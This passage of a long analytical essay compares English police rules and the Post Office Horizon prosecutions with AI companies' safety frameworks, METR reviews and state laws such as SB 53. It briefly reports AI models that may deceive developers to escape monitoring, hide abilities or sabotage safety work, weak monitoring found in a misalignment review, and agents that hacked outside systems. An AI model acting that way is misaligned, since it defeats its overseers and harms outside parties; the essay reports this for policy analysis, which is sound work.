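Five months later Liam Allan, a 22-year-old student, stood trial in Croydon on charges of rape and sexual assault that he had faced for nearly two years. The police had copied the contents of the complainant's phone, and the officer in the case had said that they held nothing relevant. Jerry Hayes, a barrister who had just taken over the prosecution, insisted on handing the material to the defence. It contained tens of thousands of messages, some of which badly undermined the allegations, and the prosecution dropped the case. A joint review by the Metropolitan Police and the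 Crown Prosecution Service blamed the failure on error and a lack of knowledge, and found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden the messages.

Prosecutors then checked 3,637 live cases of rape and serious sexual assault in England and Wales. Over about six weeks, they had stopped 47 of these cases where there were concerns about disclosure. That is a small share, but prosecutors could find only the problems that were visible in a file. The growth of digital evidence had made the old weakness much worse. In 1996 a conscientious officer could read all the material in a case. Twenty years later, a single phone might hold more text than he could read in a month, and he might be strongly tempted to search only for what supported the charge.

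### The Post Office

The Post Office was a company that investigated suspects under the same codes. It prosecuted its own sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of its branches. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the company's investigators interviewed the sub-postmaster, and its lawyers often brought charges of theft or false accounting. By 2015 the Post Office had secured about 700 convictions in cases involving Horizon data.

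Post Office investigators had to have regard to the PACE codes and to the 1996 disclosure code. They generally followed the parts that leave an obvious trace, cautioning suspects and taping interviews. They did much worse at looking for evidence that the Horizon computer system was wrong. Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. The investigator in her case reported that he could find no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on terms that included repaying the money and not blaming Horizon.

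After the Criminal Cases Review Commission referred her case and others, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had neither disclosed them nor investigated them properly. In effect, the company had made defendants prove that the system was at fault. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

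The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired High Court judge, asked the barrister Duncan Atkinson to compare the Post Office's policies and a sample of its case files with the law. In his 2023 evidence, he criticised policies that gave too little attention to the duty to follow leads pointing away from guilt. In several of the cases, investigators had not obtained the detailed Horizon data needed to test a suspect's explanation. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covered the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and left the conduct of the prosecutions for later.

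A company can defeat a disclosure rule while appearing to follow it, as happened at the Post Office in 2013. Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, had advised the company to hold regular conference calls about Horizon faults so that the information would be in one place for disclosure. He then learned of an instruction to shred the minutes. He warned the company in writing that some people there apparently believed they wouldn't have to disclose a problem if it wasn't minuted.

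Police detectives would recognise the temptation, but they work under more outside scrutiny. Since 1986 the Crown Prosecution Service, a separate body, has decided whether to continue their cases, and inspectors examine how forces work. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it had a commercial interest in the reputation of the computer system that supplied the evidence. The codes applied to its investigators, but nobody outside the company had the job of checking whether they followed them until a defendant could afford to fight the case.

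### Forty years of PACE

Few people who know the system want the Judges' Rules back. A government review in 2002 found the basic approach of PACE sound, according to Hansard (2002). In *No defence*, Ed Cape, a law professor who has often criticised changes to the Act, calls the regulation of police stations a major achievement. He mostly has in mind gains a lawyer can verify, such as recorded interviews, limits on detention and free legal advice.

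The protection is uneven. In the 2009 data, the share of detainees who asked for a solicitor ranged from 32 per cent at one station to 62 per cent at another, according to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*. Pleasence and colleagues found that differences in the suspects and their alleged offences did not fully explain such gaps. They also found that requests dropped sharply at 17, the age at which suspects then lost the right to an appropriate adult. After a High Court ruling in 2013, the government extended that safeguard to 17-year-olds. By 2020, 56 per cent of detainees overall asked for a solicitor, according to data Vicky Kemp obtained through freedom of information requests, reported by The Justice Gap.

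Some police work has also moved to settings where the codes give suspects less protection. A suspect who comes to an interview voluntarily is entitled to free legal advice, but he has no custody officer to look after him and no custody record for his solicitor to inspect. The officer who wants to question him is usually the one who explains his rights. Cape, in *PACE then and now*, describes a longer trend in which governments have repeatedly "re-balanced" the 1984 settlement towards police control. They have mostly done this openly, by amending the Act and its codes with Parliament's approval.

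## What do AI companies' safety frameworks promise, and have they been kept?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, but outsiders can check only the simpler promises in them. Anthropic, for example, has published its risk reports on time. The more important promises, about what a company will do once a model becomes dangerous, depend on the company's own judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the strictest of these, its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

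### Three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new type. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers models that could take over, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams.

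For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most on automated research. Anthropic thinks the industry should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a standard from the research institute RAND that is meant to keep out most state hackers. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, full logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews.

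OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are built on the same if-then pattern, but cover somewhat different risks.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
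| Trigger for safeguards | Four capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for each risk | "Critical capability levels" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| If competitors do less | The industry list does not bind Anthropic | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Google may not adopt some safeguards |

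Each company can rewrite its own safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a log of changes, by the day it takes effect.

Some commitments are easy to check. Anthropic writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", and it published one in February 2026 and another in August. OpenAI's central commitment is harder to check. When a model reaches the High level, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published that August, announced that the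 company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before. Anyone could see that it declared this promptly, but the framework leaves it to OpenAI's leaders to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Google DeepMind promises that once a model reaches a critical level, it will go on general release only after an internal body judges the written safety case adequate. Outsiders would need that document and a record of the decision to check whether the promise was kept. Google has sometimes been slow to publish even basic safety information. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety summary about three weeks later, explaining the delay by saying that the release was experimental.

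### From fixed rules to judgment

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained several rules of the kind the Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure had wanted for the police, in that anyone could demonstrate a breach. The company had to test its models every three months. Its tests also had to give warning before a model reached a threshold, with a sixfold margin in the scale of training.

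Update notes from Anthropic (2026) list the lapses the company found after a year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams hurry and the science of testing was too immature for precise margins. These are respectable reasons, but the lapses were visible because the rules were exact, and the new wording made later ones harder to spot.

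In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two levels. In May it narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered theft of models by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.

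OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new version focuses more sharply on the risks that matter most. The company stopped tracking persuasion, meaning AI-written content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put that change in its headline. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society would also have to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused the company. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list that September.

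OpenAI also strengthened parts of the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, credits the company with taking seriously the risk from internal use of misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

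Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had adequate safeguards. Anthropic had promised in the original policy to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

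Version 3 limits the duty to delay to two situations. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

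The timing suggests that difficulty assessing models against one of the old thresholds may also have mattered. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to automate entry-level work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current policy no longer has that threshold. Models cross the remaining one if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

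The same rewrite that weakened Anthropic's promises about stopping also committed it to explain more about why it carries on. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports and safety goals against which it grades itself, and in some cases it must obtain an outside review. A revision in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand a review and to approve the reviewers.

### Scoring the companies

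In August 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023. It used only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the public had no evidence that the company had kept its word, though its security may still have been good, since firms have reasons not to describe their defences.

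*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which appeared that December, graded the content of 12 frameworks but did not assess whether companies had followed them. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. They were low partly because the criteria came from much older industries, while AI companies had been writing such frameworks for little more than two years. But a company could have scored 52 per cent by copying the best existing practice from the other frameworks.

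Neither study could establish whether companies followed their frameworks internally, and Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits that could. Anthropic's policy promises a third-party check about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures.

### What METR was allowed to see

The closest thing to an audit has come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the public report, so outside criticism had some effect on the text.

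Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued in eight main claims that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The first was that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities. Others were that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably prevent much of the harm if it occurred.

Three METR researchers assessed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic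 had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

The public report also left out other things. Anthropic had its model Claude comment on the risk assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude's comments included the objection that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the incidents that revealed most about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still published the report.

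The chats in that headline show how hard it is to identify a breach. Anthropic promises to maintain its filters against weapons questions, but its policy allows exemptions for trusted users. The policy also lets the company depart from safeguards it has described, as long as it reports noteworthy departures. Running contractors' chats without filters may therefore have been allowed.

### The threshold for automated research

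METR had far better access for its next review. A team of about two and a half full-time equivalents worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

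The question was whether AI had sped up AI research enough to cross Anthropic's fourth threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a capability index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

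Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which put the company's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The small difference matters because Anthropic had set its threshold at exactly two.

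METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to rivals and perhaps dangerous. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether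 METR weighed the evidence well.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market flotation, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this view on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

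Anthropic had revised that threshold on 8 July, a week before the date its August report covered. The revision made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found "difficult to operationalize". Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the revised threshold.

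The declaration has modest consequences. Anthropic must now obtain a full external review of any significantly redacted risk report covering such models, and it must carry out its own list of measures. It has to stop only if one of the two competitive situations applies.

### Who should be able to rewrite the rules?

Anthropic's history supports part of the companies' case for writing their own rules. By running the tests, its staff learned that testing every three months made the results worse and that an early trigger for extra safeguards was set too low. Anthropic could change its policy quickly in response, whereas a legislature that had copied the 2023 version into an Act might still be trying to amend it. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years, while the Home Office took more than five years to make the first major revision of Code C.

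Critics answer that Anthropic's own executives and directors decided every one of those revisions. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral promise to slow or stop among his complaints about the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing steps Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, such as strict filters on biological questions and support for SB 53. According to the summary of the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

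Both could be right about the facts. A company may sincerely conclude that stopping on its own would do no good, but only once stopping has become a real possibility. The argument about competitors is a reason to bind all the companies at once, and Anthropic accepts this. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. That comes close to the approval stage in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

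AI companies can amend their own safety frameworks, whereas English detectives could ignore the Judges' Rules but not amend them. The companies publish their frameworks, which the Metropolitan Police would not do with its general orders, but they withhold much of the evidence about whether they follow them. A company that breaks a purely voluntary framework risks only criticism, while a detective who broke the Rules risked having a judge reject the suspect's statement in open court. In California, SB 53 has added the possibility of a penalty, and critics have already alleged breaches.

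That possibility seems to have affected what companies write. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework was weaker than its main policy and had no binding provisions on models used internally, which are the ones most likely to speed up the company's research.

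## What happens when a law makes a company follow its own framework?

SB 53 lets California fine a large AI developer for breaking promises the developer wrote itself. In the law's first eleven months, a watchdog group twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking such promises. OpenAI denied both accusations, and no penalty has become public. Both disputes were about what OpenAI's documents required, and no official has the job of settling that question before a case reaches court.

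### Which companies and models the law covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

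Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a framework. The clause on fines also covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duties would face no fine under it.

The computing threshold already looks too high. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Better algorithms had produced much of the improvement that used to require extra computing power. A company that trained one very large model can therefore be a frontier developer while its other models, however capable, fall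 outside the law.

AI companies usually keep these figures secret, so outsiders often can't tell which models the law covers. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, although it expects the change to bring more of its own models under the law than most competitors' models. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify them.

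### What the company decides

The framework that a large frontier developer must publish and follow has to cover ten subjects. They include industry standards, incident response, internal governance, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get round the company's oversight. On most of them the developer makes the important choice:

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | What the company chooses |
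|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Describe how it sets thresholds and tests for them | How high the thresholds are and which tests count |
| Safeguards | Describe how it applies them after testing | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| Release and heavy internal use | Describe how it reviews risks before deciding | How much risk to accept |
| Outside assessors | Describe how it uses them | Who they are and what they may see |
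| Security of unreleased models | Describe its precautions against theft and tampering | Which attackers it tries to keep out |
| Risks from internal use | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The schedule |

The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The definition specifies which dangers a company should write about, but not how close a model may come to one before the company has to act.

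Two developers could add safeguards at different points and both comply with SB 53, as long as each published its threshold and kept to it. One could add them when a model can help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and the other could wait until a model can replace the scarce specialists needed to design a new one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

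California's legislators chose this design deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a bargain in which companies use their expertise to design the precautions and public bodies check the companies' claims. However, it lists how detailed a framework must be among the questions California has to answer. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a legislature that set thresholds in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong ones, as California's seems to have done with computing power. But the bargain depends on someone checking what the companies claim.

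### Changes, statements and incidents

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which no official has to accept. Read literally, the clause would let a company weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

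SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence covers only statements. A company that honestly misreads its framework, and so fails to follow it, has still broken the law, though its honesty might reduce the fine.

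Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to the breaches of July 2026, in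 which AI agents hacked outside systems.

The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without company names.

### Finding and punishing a breach

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one. This maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the clause covers. The total could be much larger if a court counted every model or every day as a separate violation, but the Act contains no rule for counting violations.

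The chance of discovery may matter more than the size of the fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A solicitor in an English police station can check the custody record for missing entries, but SB 53 gives nobody outside a company similar access to its test results.

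Employees who know about a breach are therefore unusually important. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

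These protections are strong but cover few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who comes across a breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that its sponsor originally wanted outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to revise it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments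 in March 2026 replaced the main text with one much closer to California's SB 53. The new statement of legislative intent, on the New York State Senate website, also closely follows SB 53 in relying on developers to take "due care".

New York kept one important difference by letting its Department of Financial Services make regulations under the Act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. The state could therefore make some of its rules stricter without passing another Act, much as the Home Secretary can revise a PACE code. Large developers will pay for the office that supervises them.

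Illinois went further on checking compliance. Large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the framework duty start a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The table also uses Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* for New York's penalties and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* for the state's 72-hour deadline. The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the information on incident reports there comes from Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

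| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, and report on new models and internal use | Similar, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit |
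| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Alert an authority within 24 hours | Alert an authority within 24 hours | Alert law enforcement |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | A separate maximum for repeat violations |

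An Illinois auditor will be able to say whether a company kept its promises, but the company will still have chosen them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

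*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The "in conjunction with" condition came from the model's safety report, which OpenAI said was meant to clarify "ambiguous" wording in the framework itself.

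Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove its factual claim, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

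OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters intended. Dangerous hacking skills are more worrying in a model that can pursue a plan for days, so a rule that applied only to such models would make sense. But a company that discovers an ambiguity can resolve it before a release, whereas OpenAI resolved this one in the safety report that announced the release. If that report changed what the framework required, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, but it had no such duty if the report only explained what the framework had always meant.

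A court would have to decide which it was, with little guidance. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, though it requires courts to interpret the Act itself liberally, in line with its purposes. English detectives used to complain that they couldn't tell in advance what a judge would call a voluntary confession, but they hadn't written that rule themselves. OpenAI wrote its own rule, explained afterwards what it meant, and ran the tests that placed the model outside its scope.

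The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws. It would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The next dispute concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's separate document for regulators. It commits the company to assessing each new model in four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI must give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier determines the safeguards.

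In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, checked the safety documents for the June preview of GPT-5.6, the July release of GPT-5.6 and the September release of GPT-6 Astra. They found no tiers and no sections on the four categories in any of them.

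OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk.

That reply is stronger for some categories than for others. A published cyber rating gives readers much of what a cyber tier would have. Harmful manipulation does not obviously fall within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the Act may not require a company to publish its findings on manipulation. Loss of control clearly falls within the definition, but according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of it.

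For loss of control, OpenAI seems to have a problem whether or not it assigned the tiers privately. SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a frontier model to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out, its public report was arguably incomplete. If it never assigned them, it did not follow its framework. OpenAI could answer that a particular model used too little computing power to count as a frontier model, or that the preview went to outsiders mainly for evaluation, which the Act does not treat as deployment. It made neither argument in its published reply.

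No official ruling on the complaint has appeared. Two weeks later, the California Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the July breaches and mentioned continued monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit that followed in November, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws on its first page.

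### Does the law reward vague promises?

A company that can be fined only for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. If companies are acting on that incentive, they have probably made the frameworks written since January 2026 vaguer than the older ones, or moved their firmest promises into documents the law does not cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main policies, which is some evidence of such a move. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, a company can break a stronger promise made elsewhere without violating its framework. It still could not lie about breaking that promise, because the ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

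The evidence that the law has made promises vaguer is weaker. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop unilaterally. The timing suggests a link, but Anthropic blamed competition and had been loosening parts of its policy since 2024. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, when no American law required it to follow its framework. Frameworks were also vague to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave them a median score of only 18 per cent just before the law took effect. Scoring the current versions the same way would be the best available test.

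Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's legal document covers manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a main category in its Preparedness Framework. The EU Code of Practice is probably part of the reason, since OpenAI wrote the document for both sets of rules. Because OpenAI had put the tiers in writing, the Midas Project could point out that they were missing. Anthropic's February rewrite also added some promises that outsiders can check, such as regular risk reports.

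Companies have also asked for tougher law. Anthropic proposed a lower threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI was under heavy pressure after the July breaches, but a company that dislikes being the only one bound by a strict promise may still be content with a rule that also binds its competitors.

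The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project is a campaigning group that looks for failures, and two disputes with one company are a small sample. But its complaints fit the timing of the Codex case, where OpenAI clarified the rule when a stricter reading would have been most inconvenient. So far there is better evidence that companies interpret their promises in their own favour, and put them where it suits them, than that SB 53 has made them promise less.

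### A promise to the Attorney General

California had already obtained safety promises from OpenAI by another route. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets, so the company had a strong reason to satisfy him when it wanted to reorganise its for-profit business. His office investigated for a year and a half and negotiated at length. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) then announced concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

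The safety undertakings were mostly about who makes decisions. OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit's safety and security committee would keep the power to halt a release, and that the for-profit company's directors would put the nonprofit's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. The committee's chair may attend the for-profit board's meetings.

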